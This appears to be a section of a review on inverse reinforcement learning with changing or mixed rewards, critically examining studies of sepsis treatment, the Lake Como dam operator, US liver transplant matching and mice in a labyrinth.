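In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) also look for unequal treatment, but "intent" in the title does not mean a reward class. They propose to learn how clinicians treat one group of patients, apply the learned policy to another group, and compare the policy's choices with the treatment those patients received. For instance, a policy learned from men's treatment would estimate how clinicians would have treated a woman with the same measurements if she had been a man.

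Jeong and colleagues prepared two sets of sepsis data. One covers 9,306 patients from MIMIC, with 72 hourly steps per patient, and the other covers 54,594 patients from 12 hospitals in New England. The actions are doses of fluids and vasopressors. They describe several methods, including IRL, but in their experiments they based the reward on outcomes they chose themselves, such as survival and a mean blood pressure of 60–80 mmHg.

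The results Jeong and colleagues report come from behavioural cloning, which predicts actions directly without inferring a reward. The model predicted dose levels with an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a correct case above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. They leave the comparison between the learned policy and actual treatment to future work.

The study's evidence of differences between patients consists of plots of average doses over time. Women generally received less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar until late in the treatment. Dosing patterns also differed between racial groups. These averages don't adjust for how ill the patients were, so they can't show whether patients with similar needs were treated differently. The study also provides no evidence that clinicians pursued different goals for different groups, because it doesn't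 recover rewards from their decisions.

### A switching model of sepsis treatment

True mixture or switching models are rare in this field. The closest example is THEMES, described in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023). Yang, Gao and Chi fitted it to records from Christiana Care, a US hospital system. They assumed that a clinician's reward can change as a patient's illness progresses from a common infection to severe shock.

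The researchers began with 52,919 visits by patients with suspected infection and trained 100 models to predict septic shock from measurements taken before the first treatment. They kept only patients who did not develop shock even though more than 80% of the models predicted it, assuming that good treatment had prevented it. This left 195 trajectories. Some of these patients may have avoided shock because the treatment worked, but others may have been less ill than the models predicted.

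THEMES models one decision, whether to schedule antibiotics. It divides each patient's trajectory into stages in which the measurements follow a similar pattern, and sorts these stages into 11 clusters. An EM procedure then groups the stages by how clinicians acted, which gives three policies. The method also estimates a reward for each pairing of stage and policy, uses these rewards to adjust the boundaries between stages, and repeats the process.

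The team tested the model on ten random splits of the data, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The AUC in the table is the same measure as the AUROC above.

| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for all trajectories | 0.817 | 74.0% |
| Mixture of whole trajectories | 0.807 | 74.8% |
| Stages, without reward feedback | 0.904 | 86.5% |
| Full THEMES | 0.905 | 86.7% |

The mixture of whole trajectories was no better than a single reward, so these data don't support the existence of several lasting kinds of clinician or patient. Letting the reward change within a trajectory improved prediction considerably, but most of the improvement came from dividing the trajectories into stages. The reward feedback added almost nothing to AUC or accuracy.

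The improvement also doesn't show that clinicians' goals changed. The stages come from the patient's measurements, so a clinician who always wants to prevent organ failure could act differently in each stage. A single reward can lead to different actions in different states, so in principle it should allow for this. But the single-reward model may have lacked information about the patient's history that the stages supplied.

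Yang and colleagues do not describe the three policy clusters, so readers cannot tell whether any of them reflects, for example, caution about antibiotics or urgency. They chose three by running EM until clusters became empty or the likelihood stopped improving much. The study therefore supports using switching to predict treatment, but whether the classes are stable or interpretable remains unknown.

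### How data preparation changes learned policies

The most systematic tests of data preparation use ordinary reinforcement learning, where the analyst chooses the reward, such as 100 points for survival. They therefore measure how data preparation affects the learned policy, and do not directly measure how stable inferred rewards are.

Lu and colleagues analysed 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC. They started from a standard model and changed one thing at a time:

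- whether the patient's state includes past treatment
- whether time bins last one hour or four
- whether the reward reflects short-term risk of death or longer-term outcomes
- which of two common neural networks summarizes the patient's history
- which random seed starts the training

Lu and colleagues found that the learned policy was sensitive to all five. Some of these effects are reasonable, since a patient who has already received large amounts of vasopressors may need a different next step from one who has received none. The effect of the seed is harder to defend because the seed has no medical meaning. They advise caution when interpreting the recommendations.

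Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. A stay shorter than one step drops out of the data, so eight-hour steps exclude some patients whom one-hour steps include. To compare the step lengths on the same patients, Sun and Tang used only those present in all four versions of the data. They also converted actions between step lengths so that they could test a policy learned with one length on data prepared with another.

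The effect of the time step depended on how the policy was trained. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour. The pattern was different when the algorithm learned this estimate with a neural network during training. The usual choice of a four-hour step therefore affects the results, although there is no single best replacement.

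Inferred rewards are probably sensitive to the same choices. Yu and colleagues must compute a new policy for each set of weights they try, so errors in that step affect which weights they keep. Riachi and colleagues warn that such errors are likely for treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave, because the records contain little evidence about the effects of those treatments.

Direct tests on rewards are much more limited. Bovenzi and colleagues varied the clustering of states and kept 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories, and they report that the general trends persisted. Yu and colleagues found that starting from equal weights gave a better initial fit than starting from zeros. No published study appears to have compared rewards inferred from the same patients with one-hour and four-hour steps. This would take fairly little work, since Sun and Tang have published their code.

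### Different values or different patients

Even a stable reward could misrepresent clinicians' values, because clinicians act on what they see at the bedside, hear from the family or remember from an earlier admission, and much of this is missing from the model's state. Two clinicians may treat apparently identical patients differently because the patients differ in a way that the data don't record.

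Two hypothetical clinicians have the same preferences. Among patients with low blood pressure, both give fluids to 80% of those with healthy hearts but only 20% of those with heart failure, for whom extra fluid is dangerous. Three quarters of the first clinician's patients have healthy hearts, compared with one quarter of the second's, so the first gives fluids to 65% of patients and the second to 35%. If the state includes blood pressure but not heart failure, a Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ will infer that the first clinician favours fluids by 0.62 units of reward and that the second opposes them by the same amount.

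A mixture model could turn this into a "liberal" and a "restrictive" class. As with pedestrians' hidden destinations, these classes could be stable and reappear in another hospital that also sends its heart patients to a specialist.

Yu and colleagues labelled a patient's data "expert" if the patient needed only one period of ventilation and passed the breathing test, and "non-expert" otherwise. Their model matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in the expert data and 63.4% of those for patients who went back on the ventilator. They attribute the gap to differences in the clinicians' rewards. But an excellent clinician with very ill patients would also produce "non-expert" data, so the labels may describe the patients better than the clinicians.

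The right goal sometimes depends on the patient. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, cite research reporting that the blood pressure at which organ injury may occur differs between groups of patients. They make the reward a function of fixed characteristics such as age and weight, and test the approach on sepsis data. This can account for recorded differences between patients without adding classes, but not for unrecorded ones.

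Real differences between clinicians are also plausible. Riachi and colleagues suggest that those who treat early may favour prevention, while those who order many tests may accept higher costs to reduce risk. To test this, a researcher would need to know who made each decision. The studies above fit patient trajectories, and several clinicians may treat one patient over a few days. As with the Porto taxi trips, a class would describe a trajectory and not necessarily any one clinician.

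A stronger design would compare clinicians whose shifts, rather than their specialities, determine which patients they treat. Unrecorded differences between patients should then mostly average out. It would also help to focus on decisions where clinicians really disagree. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding small sets of such situations. The method compares treatments and does not infer rewards, but a mixture model could start from the same situations.

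Rewards can also be learned from clinicians' notes. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score discharge summaries from 1 to 5 for how well the patient's illness and recovery went. They learned a single reward for 25,370 intensive-care stays by comparing these scores. This method doesn't assume that every recorded treatment was nearly optimal. But clinicians write the summaries after they know the outcome, so the reward reflects how well a stay went rather than what a clinician was aiming for at the time.

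A change in treatment guidelines could provide a better external check. The US sepsis guidelines changed in 2016, and Jeong and colleagues plan to compare patients treated under different versions. If the inferred reward shifted soon after the change while the mix of patients stayed the same, a change in clinicians' priorities would be a more likely explanation than unrecorded illness. Researchers would still have to check whether the new guidelines led to more testing, because that would change the recorded states as well as the decisions.

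## Decisions that changed over decades: a dam and liver transplants

Researchers can use dated events, such as new guidelines, as an external check only if they have data from many years before and after them. Two studies have such data, one covering 65 years of water releases from Lake Como in northern Italy and the other 25 years of liver transplants in the US.

### Water releases at Lake Como

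Likmeta and colleagues, who sorted highway drivers into four reward classes, applied a version of that method to the operator of the Lake Como dam. Snowmelt fills the lake from May to July. Farmers downstream want the operator to save this water for the summer, when inflow no longer meets their needs. But a full lake is more likely to flood the city of Como, which lies at the lowest point of the shore.

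The data consist of daily lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010. In the model, the operator chooses each day's release based on the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the current demand for water and the releases of the last two days. The reward has three features:

- the supply deficit, which is the gap between demand and the amount released
- a flood penalty for small releases when the lake is high
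- a drought penalty for large releases when the lake is low

As in the driving study, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A single reward for all 65 years puts a weight of 0.47 on floods, 0.34 on the supply deficit and 0.19 on drought. Likmeta and colleagues compared this result with efficient release policies from an earlier study, which cannot reduce flooding further without increasing the deficit. The historical releases were close to efficient, and they controlled floods well but left large deficits. This supports the high weight on floods, but only as an average over the whole period.

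### How the method finds the years of change

To let the reward change, the team treated each year as one trajectory and divided the 65 years into K consecutive intervals, each with its own reward. This method, called change-point detection, is stricter than a general switching model because an old reward cannot return. If the operator went back to 1960s priorities, the model would need a new interval.

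The method first fits a reward to every possible run of consecutive years, about 2,100 in all, and records how poorly each reward explains the operator's behaviour. It then looks for the K intervals with the lowest total error. There are 635,376 ways to place four breaks in 65 years, but the computer doesn't have to try them all. If $c(u,v)$ is the error for the interval from year $u$ to year $v$, the lowest error for dividing the first $v$ years into $j$ intervals is

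$$C_j(v)=\min_{u<v}\left[\,C_{j-1}(u)+c(u+1,v)\,\right]$$

The computer tries each possible start of the last interval and looks up the best division of the years before it. For given errors and K, this search always finds the best break years, so they don't depend on a random seed, as an EM solution can.

They do depend on K, the number of intervals. As with the driving classes, the error alone is not enough to choose K. Likmeta and colleagues found a large improvement from one interval to two and smaller ones after that. They considered four or five intervals suitable and chose five because that division was the easiest to interpret.

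Another common approach adds a fixed penalty for each interval, but then the result depends on the penalty. Suppose the errors with one to five intervals are 100, 60, 50, 44 and 40. The total of error and penalties is lowest with five intervals if the penalty is 3 per interval, with four if it is 5, and with three if it is 8. The break years can also move when K changes, so a break that appeared with three, four and five intervals would be more convincing. The paper plots the intervals for several values of K but interprets only the solution with five.

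### Floods, droughts and the five intervals

The first two intervals are 1946–1949 and 1950–1959. Likmeta and colleagues interpret them as years when the operator was learning to run a new dam, with an overall preference for avoiding floods. The table gives the weights for the other three intervals.

| Years | Supply deficit | Floods | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1988 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
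| 1989–2002 | 0.06 together with drought | 0.94 | – |
| 2003–2010 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The team attributes the 1989 break to a flood in 1987, when the lake reached its highest recorded level, and to the floods that followed. It attributes the 2003 break to a drying climate, with extreme droughts in the summers of 2003, 2005 and 2006.

The timing fits only roughly. If the 1987 flood changed the operator's priorities, 1988 should belong to the new interval, as Likmeta and colleagues point out. The droughts of 2005 and 2006 came too late to cause the 2003 break. The paper gives no dated event for the breaks in 1950 and 1960.

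By a rough calculation, four breaks placed at random would produce at least two such matches about 9% of the time. This counts a break as a match if it comes in the same year as an event or up to two years later, so the 1987 flood and the three droughts cover 9 of the 64 possible break years. The 9% figure understates the chance of a coincidence, because the two-year limit is just long enough to include the 1989 break, and other floods could also have counted as events.

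The fit did not use the dates of floods or droughts, but the team relied on its knowledge of these events when it chose five intervals, and the paper doesn't report any predictions made beforehand. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2020), already presents as given that the operator's intentions changed under external forces. The events therefore make the five intervals plausible but are not a fully independent check.

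Other work on the same lake does support the idea that extreme years affect its operation. *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation* (Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues, 2015) simulated about 50 years of releases as a series of negotiations between two software agents, one representing flood prevention and the other irrigation. In *Modelling water operators' time varying risk aversion* (Mason, Giuliani and colleagues, 2016), an agent's willingness to compromise depends on how well the system has recently served that agent's objective. For example, the flood agent would concede less after a bad flood.

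The 2015 simulation reproduced the recorded releases well, along with changes in risk aversion after very wet and very dry periods. But the model assumes that recent extremes change priorities, so a good fit shows only that this assumption is enough to explain the releases. Matteo Giuliani worked on both this study and the Likmeta study, so it isn't an independent replication.

*Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems* (Mason, Giuliani and colleagues, 2018) bases its negotiation model on availability bias, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind. If this bias shapes preferences, concern about floods should jump after a flood and then fade as people forget. A model with five constant rewards cannot represent that fading.

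### Could the weather have caused the breaks?

A change in rainfall should not change the inferred reward, because the model accounts for the lake level and the inflow, and the same reward can lead to large releases in wet years and small ones in dry years. But the model is simplified, so a change in weather could still appear as a change in the inferred reward.

The first is that the model describes the average release as a linear function of the state. Suppose an operator always releases 100 units of water when the lake is below 1 metre, and an extra 200 units for each metre above that. A linear fit would show no response to the lake level in a dry decade, with levels between 0 and 1 metre, but a strong response in a wet decade, with levels between 1 and 2 metres. The two fitted policies differ even though the rule stayed the same, so inferring rewards from them could suggest that the operator's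 priorities had changed.

The flood and drought features may cause a more serious problem. The text describes both as depending on the lake level, but the printed formulas contain only the release. The flood penalty falls from 1 to 0 as the release rises from 5 to 120, and the drought penalty rises from 0 to 1 as the release rises from 5 to 500. If the team's program used these formulas, a high flood weight means a preference for large releases, and a high drought weight means a preference for small ones. Leaving demand aside, an operator who always released 114 units would appear to care equally about both, and one who always released 60 would appear to put 95% of the weight on drought. Dry years force any operator to release less, so the droughts themselves could then have produced the 2003 break.

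The printed formula for the supply deficit is also reversed, since it is positive when the release exceeds demand. These may all be misprints, but the weights would still depend on the units. The flood and drought penalties never exceed 1, while the deficit is an amount of water. If the team had measured the deficit in units ten times as large, the same reward for 1960–1988 would have weights of 0.90 on the deficit, 0.06 on floods and 0.04 on drought.

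Likmeta and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the choice of features. They also consider the extreme flood weight, 0.94, a sign of poor reward design. A feature can receive such a weight because small changes in policy barely affect it. The correction for noisy estimates may limit this problem, but the high weight alone does not prove that the operator was preoccupied with floods.

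There is evidence that the region's water supply has changed. *Considering Hydrological Change in Reservoir Planning and Management* reports significant hydrological changes at Lake Maggiore, another regulated lake, on the border between Switzerland and Italy. A simulation could help show whether the breaks at Lake Como came from the weather or from a change in the operator's priorities. Researchers could give an artificial operator one fixed reward, let it run the dam with the real inflows from 1946 to 2010, and apply the same method to its releases. If breaks still appeared near 1989 and 2003, the weather would be enough to explain them. Otherwise, a change in priorities would be more likely, although a change of staff could also be responsible.

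### Changing beliefs about transplant patients

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied how the matching of donated livers with patients changed in the US. Their model, unlike the one in the dam study, assumes that the decision-maker has one lasting goal but is unsure which patient characteristics matter for it, and revises these beliefs with experience. For instance, a surgeon who wants patients to survive may give more weight to kidney function after seeing how patients with kidney failure fare. A switching model would have to describe this as a move to another fixed reward class, even though the goal has not changed.

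A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which each choice depends on the current situation but doesn't affect later situations. Here, each donated liver presents a new choice among patients. The vector $x_t(a)$ lists the features of patient $a$ and their match with liver $t$. The value of choosing that patient is $\rho_t\cdot x_t(a)$, where $\rho_t$ contains the feature weights. A Boltzmann policy converts these values into the probability of choosing each patient. The decision-maker draws $\rho_t$ from a belief centred on $\beta_t$, here a list of average weights.

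The paper offers two models of how beliefs change. In the first, the decision-maker learns from outcomes by Bayes' rule, and the analyst also estimates the true reward. The second assumes only that $\beta_t$ moves by a small random step from one decision to the next, much like the smoothly varying weights on goal maps. Hüyük and colleagues fitted the second model to the real transplant data. It doesn't estimate a true reward, so the fit can't show whether $\beta_t$ moved because people learned something, began to want something else or followed a new rule. *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) also models decision-makers who change as they learn from experience.

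The data come from the OPTN, the national transplant registry, and cover patients who joined the waiting list between 1995 and 2020. Hüyük and colleagues used completed transplants, not offers that a hospital could accept or decline. They excluded patients who never received a liver, transplants with a patient or donor under 18, and patients with missing values. From the rest, they sampled 2,500 donated livers, or about 100 per year. For each liver, the model compares the recipient with only two other patients, drawn at random from those waiting at the time.

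The eight features are blood-type mismatch, age, weight difference, dialysis, life support and three laboratory values. The laboratory values are creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails; and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. A feature's importance is the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all eight weights. As with the walkers' weights, a feature's importance can rise because other weights shrink.

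### Comparing the weights with the rules

In 2002, the US began to rank patients by the MELD score, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months. Apart from a constant, the original score is

$$9.57\ln(\text{creatinine})+11.2\ln(\text{INR})+3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin})$$

Creatinine and INR were the least important features in 2000. Their importance rose sharply during the 2000s, then fell, and rose again after 2015. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the first rise to MELD and the fall to the growing use of exception points, which gave extra priority to patients whose laboratory values understated their need, such as those with liver cancer. They attribute the second rise to a 2015 limit on exception points.

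Some of these events are stronger checks than others. The introduction of MELD has a clear date, and anyone who knew the formula could have predicted that creatinine and INR would become more important. The 2015 limit also has a date and an expected direction. The growing use of exception points has no single date, so it could explain a decline in almost any year.

Bilirubin fits less well, because its importance did not increase until 2008 even though it is part of MELD. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin, which has a low weight in the score, made little difference until patients became sicker. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the delay.

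The model had no information about the rules, so the agreement with MELD is evidence that it can detect a change. But the paper's supplement requires analysts to know the relevant events beforehand, and states that searching for trends and then explaining them "would not be valid use of the method". The main analysis comes close to this, since it describes three trends and then matches them with events, without mentioning any earlier prediction.

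The match is also weak evidence of clinicians' values, because national rules largely determine which patients are considered first, and the recovered weights partly describe those rules. *Liver Timeline*, from HRSA, the US agency that oversees the transplant system, shows that the first policy, from 1987, already awarded points for medical urgency, blood group and waiting time. The growing weight on creatinine and INR may therefore reflect a new way to measure urgency rather than a greater concern for it.

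### Other explanations for the transplant trends

The weight on creatinine may have declined after its first rise because of patients with liver cancer, who can have normal creatinine and still receive priority through exception points. Cancer is not among the eight features, so fitting the model to such cases would lower creatinine's weight even if clinicians cared about kidney function as much as before.

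A change in the patients could have a similar effect. Under the MELD formula, an increase in creatinine from 1 to 2 mg/dL adds 6.6 points, but an increase from 3 to 4 adds only 2.8. If the study used the raw laboratory values, its linear model would give creatinine a lower weight when more patients had severe kidney disease, even if the ranking rule stayed the same. Hüyük and colleagues mention that patients generally became sicker over these years.

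Location is also missing. Until February 2020, livers went first to patients in the area around the donor hospital, so the two randomly drawn patients may have lived too far away to have a realistic chance of receiving the liver. If transplant recipients were sicker in some areas than in others, the weights for laboratory values could reflect part of that difference.

Data preparation adds uncertainty. Two versions of the paper describe the same exclusions, but one reports 109,487 remaining patients and the other 31,059. If hospitals recorded INR less consistently before MELD required it, excluding patients with missing values would also have affected the early years most.

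The two versions also use different smoothing settings, which let a typical weight drift by 0.05 over 100 decisions in one version and by 0.07 in the other. The model estimates each weight from both earlier and later decisions, so stronger smoothing spreads a sudden change over a longer period, including the years before it happened. The curves therefore don't show precisely when a change happened, and the paper doesn't report how much they differ under other settings.

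Hüyük and colleagues used simulated decisions based on real patients to test how their model handles a sudden change. The simulated clinicians at first considered only waiting time, switched to MELD a third of the way through the record, and switched back after another third. The table shows the average error in the estimated weights.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| One reward for the whole record | 1.158 ± 0.041 |
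| Change-point detection, 10 intervals | 0.369 ± 0.060 |
| Change-point detection, 5 intervals | 0.310 ± 0.032 |
| Smoothly drifting weights | 0.308 ± 0.024 |

The drifting model, which the paper calls the most accurate, beats the model with five intervals by far too little to matter. A good fit from either model is therefore no evidence of whether the real change was gradual or sudden.

In another simulation, the decision-maker never changed, and a single reward predicted choices better than the drifting model, with an error of 0.024 against 0.047. Change-point detection did worse still, with errors of 0.065 for five intervals and 0.112 for ten. The extra flexibility let these models fit changes that hadn't happened. In a simpler simulation with two features, the drifting model did better than the single reward, but the single-reward errors varied widely between runs (0.18 ± 0.14).

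No such comparison exists for the real transplants. Hüyük and colleagues argue that they cannot hold out real decisions for testing because the model needs the whole sequence to infer how beliefs evolved. That argument applies to holding out several consecutive years, but the study used only 2,500 of the available transplants. The rest come from the same years, so they could be used to test the predictions, and fitting the model to a second sample of 2,500 would show whether the curves reappear.

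The introduction of MELD in 2002 also allows a sharper test than fitting a smooth curve. Researchers could estimate the weights separately for the two years before and the two years after it, then repeat the comparison around dates when no rule changed. If MELD caused the shift, creatinine, INR and bilirubin should gain much more weight in 2002 than at the other dates.

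## Mice in a labyrinth: the experiment and the first reward maps

The dam and transplant studies looked for priorities that changed over decades, while neuroscientists have looked for changes within seconds, using a record of every turn that mice took in a maze. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave 20 mice, one at a time, free access to a dark labyrinth for seven hours.

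The labyrinth branches like a tree. Corridors lead from a single entrance through six levels of T-junctions, 63 in all, to 64 dead ends, for a total of 127 nodes. A short tunnel connects the entrance to the mouse's home cage. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at a port in one of the dead ends. The port released a drop of about 0.03 mL when a mouse poked its nose in, then gave no more for 90 seconds. The other ten mice had water in the cage and got none in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, so the team excluded it.

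The direct path from the entrance to the port takes six steps between nodes. The thirsty mice learned it after about ten drinks, and late in the night they made no wrong turns on about three quarters of their walks from the entrance to the port. But only about half of their trips into the maze, or bouts, began with a walk to the port, and they went on exploring after about 90% of drinks. They spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, compared with 95% for the other mice.

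Unlike most of the driving studies, this experiment controlled whether the mice wanted water. A reward model should therefore assign value to water for the first cohort but not for the second.

### Goal maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, developed a model in which a mouse's reward can change gradually during a bout. It blends K goal maps, so the reward at node $s$, $t$ seconds into the bout, is a weighted sum:

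$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Here $u_k(s)$ is the value of node $s$ on map $k$, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. Suppose one map has a 1 at the water port, another has a 1 at home, and both have zeros elsewhere. With weights of 6 and 2, the port is worth 6 and home is worth 2. A few seconds later the weights might be 3 and 5, and home would be the better place to go.

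The weights follow a slow random walk:

$$\alpha_{k,t}=\alpha_{k,t-1}+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

A small $\sigma$ keeps a weight from changing sharply from one second to the next. This reflects the team's belief that thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with individual decisions. The maps also reduce the number of unknowns. A separate reward for every node in every second of a 20-second bout would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 values, while two maps and their weights require 2 × (127 + 20) = 294.

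A Boltzmann policy turns the rewards into choices. At each second, the modelled mouse plans as if its current reward would last forever, as in the discrete switching models. Ashwood and colleagues considered modelling a mouse that foresees its own changes of reward, but they did not find this clearly more plausible, and it would take longer to compute.

The fitting method alternates between maps and weights:

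1. Start with random maps and random weights.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the recorded steps more probable, with a penalty for large values.
3. Hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights in the same way, with a penalty for sudden changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solution settles.

The weights depend only on the time since the start of the bout, and all bouts in the fit share them. The model therefore assumes, for example, that every mouse wants the same things five seconds into every bout. This is reasonable only if the bouts follow a similar course. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, consider that restriction a significant limit on the method's use. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, have since presented a more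 general framework, which they apply to mice learning a different labyrinth and to mice catching crickets.

The individual maps are also less certain than the total reward. In the example with weights of 6 and 2, we could replace the two maps with a "sum" map, which has 0.71 at both the port and home, and a "difference" map, which has 0.71 at the port and −0.71 at home. With weights of 5.66 and 2.83, these maps still give values of 6 at the port and 2 at home. If we convert the weights at every second in the same way, the penalties in steps 2 and 3 don't change either, so the fitting objective has the same value for both pairs of maps. In simulations the method did return the true maps, so this may cause little trouble in practice. But the total reward, which the team also plots, is safer to interpret.

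### Water, then home

For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 bouts and tested it on another 40. One map had a large reward at the water port and the other had one at home. The port was the most rewarding place at the start of a bout, but home became more rewarding after about 6 seconds.

For the other cohort, the model returned a home map and an "explore" map. The explore map has positive values at many nodes, a very low value at home, and a high peak at a node close to home. Its weight is positive at the start of a bout, which gives the mouse a reason to leave the cage, and the weight of the home map rises later. For these mice, the reward at the port was almost equal to the average reward at the other nodes. The model therefore passes the basic test of assigning a special value to water only for the mice that could drink there.

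The team also tested the method on simulated data that met its assumptions. They generated 200 trajectories in the labyrinth from a water map and a home map, and the fit recovered both maps and their weights. Held-out log-likelihood was highest with two maps, the number used in the simulation.

As another check, the model fitted to the thirsty mice generated 200 new trajectories of eight steps each. Of these, 191 reached the water port, compared with 199 of the 200 real trajectories in the same time. Two older IRL methods, which assume a constant reward, produced none that reached the port. This makes sense because a run from home to the port and back requires a reason to leave home and a reason to return, and a constant reward that depends only on location can hardly provide both.

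The figure of 199 out of 200 is so high because the team's method of choosing trajectories produced an unusual sample. In the full experiment, only about half of the thirsty mice's bouts began with a walk to the port.

### Selecting and padding the trajectories

Ashwood and colleagues prepared the data separately for each cohort:

1. They assigned the position of the mouse's nose to the nearest node and kept one position per second.
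2. They wrote each bout as a string of characters, with one character for each node.
3. They compared every pair of bouts by Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.
4. They ran DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that builds groups out of items with enough close neighbours. Two bouts counted as neighbours if their distance was at most 3 for the thirsty mice, or at most 6 for the others.
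5. They kept only the largest cluster, which contained 200 bouts for the thirsty mice and 207 for the others.
6. They gave all bouts in a cluster the same length, equal to the 75th percentile. They cut longer bouts short and padded shorter ones with the home location.

The team clustered the bouts because they varied greatly between mice and over the night, and the model requires bouts with similar goals and a similar time course. Clustering also removed roughly the first 25 bouts of each mouse, which was acceptable because the team were not studying learning. They set the distance thresholds to obtain about 200 bouts per cohort and did not tune them further. They padded bouts with the home location, which seemed natural because the mice spent more than half of the night in the cage. They say little padding was necessary because Levenshtein distance already favours bouts of similar length.

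Each mouse made more than 100 bouts, so the 200 selected bouts are less than a fifth of those the thirsty mice made. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, worry that this kind of selection distorts the natural statistics of behaviour. Zhu and colleagues later fitted their switching model to the same 200 bouts, so agreement between the two studies cannot show that the selection was harmless.

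### How the selection could favour these rewards

Runs to water resemble each other much more than explorations do. Two direct runs to the port at the same pace have a distance of 0, while two 20-second explorations of opposite halves of the maze could differ at almost every position, for a distance close to 20. A threshold of 3 groups the two runs and separates the two explorations, unless a chain of intermediate bouts links the explorations. Suppose a mouse heads for water on half of its bouts and explores a different part of the maze on each of the others. The largest cluster will then consist almost entirely of runs to water, and fitting a model to it will make it seem that the mouse always wants water when it sets out.

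The same process may explain why an explore map appeared only in the second cohort. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both cohorts explored with almost exactly the same efficiency and had very similar turning habits, so the thirsty mice did explore, but most of their exploration was probably left out of the data used to fit the model. *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024) fitted a switching model to each thirsty mouse without this clustering and found that the mice were in a water-seeking class only 30–40% of the time.

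Selecting bouts of similar length could also create the rising reward for home. In the full data, mice left the maze at an almost constant rate, however long they had been inside, which gives no sign of a growing wish to go home. But suppose a mouse has a 5% chance of leaving in each second, and an analyst keeps only the bouts that last 16 to 20 seconds, about a tenth of the total. In the selected data, the chance of leaving is zero for the first 15 seconds, then rises from 22% in the sixteenth second to 100% in the twentieth. A model with time-varying weights would fit this as a sharp rise in the value of home.

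Padding has a similar effect because it adds seconds at home to the end of every short bout. Even without padding, each bout begins when the mouse leaves the cage and ends when it returns, so the data for both cohorts always contain some form of "leave, then go home". What the mouse does in between is more informative.

For the second cohort, the threshold of 6 may have shaped that part too. Two strings of at most six characters are never more than 6 apart, so the method treats all very short bouts as neighbours, wherever the mice went. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that several mice in this cohort made unusually many bouts of 2 to 12 seconds, in which they ran to the central junction, turned around and left. If many of these are among the 207 selected bouts, the peak of the explore map near home may only mark where the mice turned around. The selected trajectories are available with the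 team's code, *dynamic irl*, so this would be easy to check.

Turning habits could also explain why reward is spread more widely on the explore map. Exploring mice tend to keep moving forward and to alternate left and right turns. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated walkers with four such turning tendencies and no preferred places. These walkers visited the outermost dead ends 1.97 times as often as the innermost ones, close to the real mice's ratio of 2.20 in the second cohort. A reward that depends only on location cannot represent a turning habit, so a model might fit the same visits by assigning extra reward to the outer nodes.

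Held-out log-likelihood cannot reveal any of these problems, because the held-out bouts come from the same cluster as the training bouts. The simulated labyrinth data don't test the selection either, because they were generated by the two-map model. A better test would simulate mice that explore on half of their bouts and leave at a constant rate, then apply the same clustering, padding and fit. If the model still recovered a water map followed by a home map, the selection alone could produce the result.

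### Thirst, fatigue or an empty port

The port is six steps from the entrance, so a mouse that passes one node per second reaches it after about 6 seconds, which is when the home weight overtakes the water weight in the model. The crossover therefore roughly marks when the mouse turns around, which casts doubt on Ashwood and colleagues' suggestion that the water weight falls because satiation and fatigue set in.

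Animals that made over 100 bouts in a night are unlikely to tire within a few seconds. Rosenberg's team found that the mice's speed hardly changed after the first minute or so. The mice were also most likely to re-enter the maze soon after returning to the cage, which would be surprising if they had gone home because they were tired.

Satiation is more plausible, since each visit could bring a drink, but the 90-second time-out is a simpler explanation. In the model, the mouse's state is only its location, so the port gives the same reward for every second the mouse stays there. The model can therefore account for a mouse leaving only by lowering the value of water. In the real maze, the port was empty after one drop, so a mouse that valued water at 6 and home at 2 throughout the bout would still benefit from leaving after drinking and coming back later.

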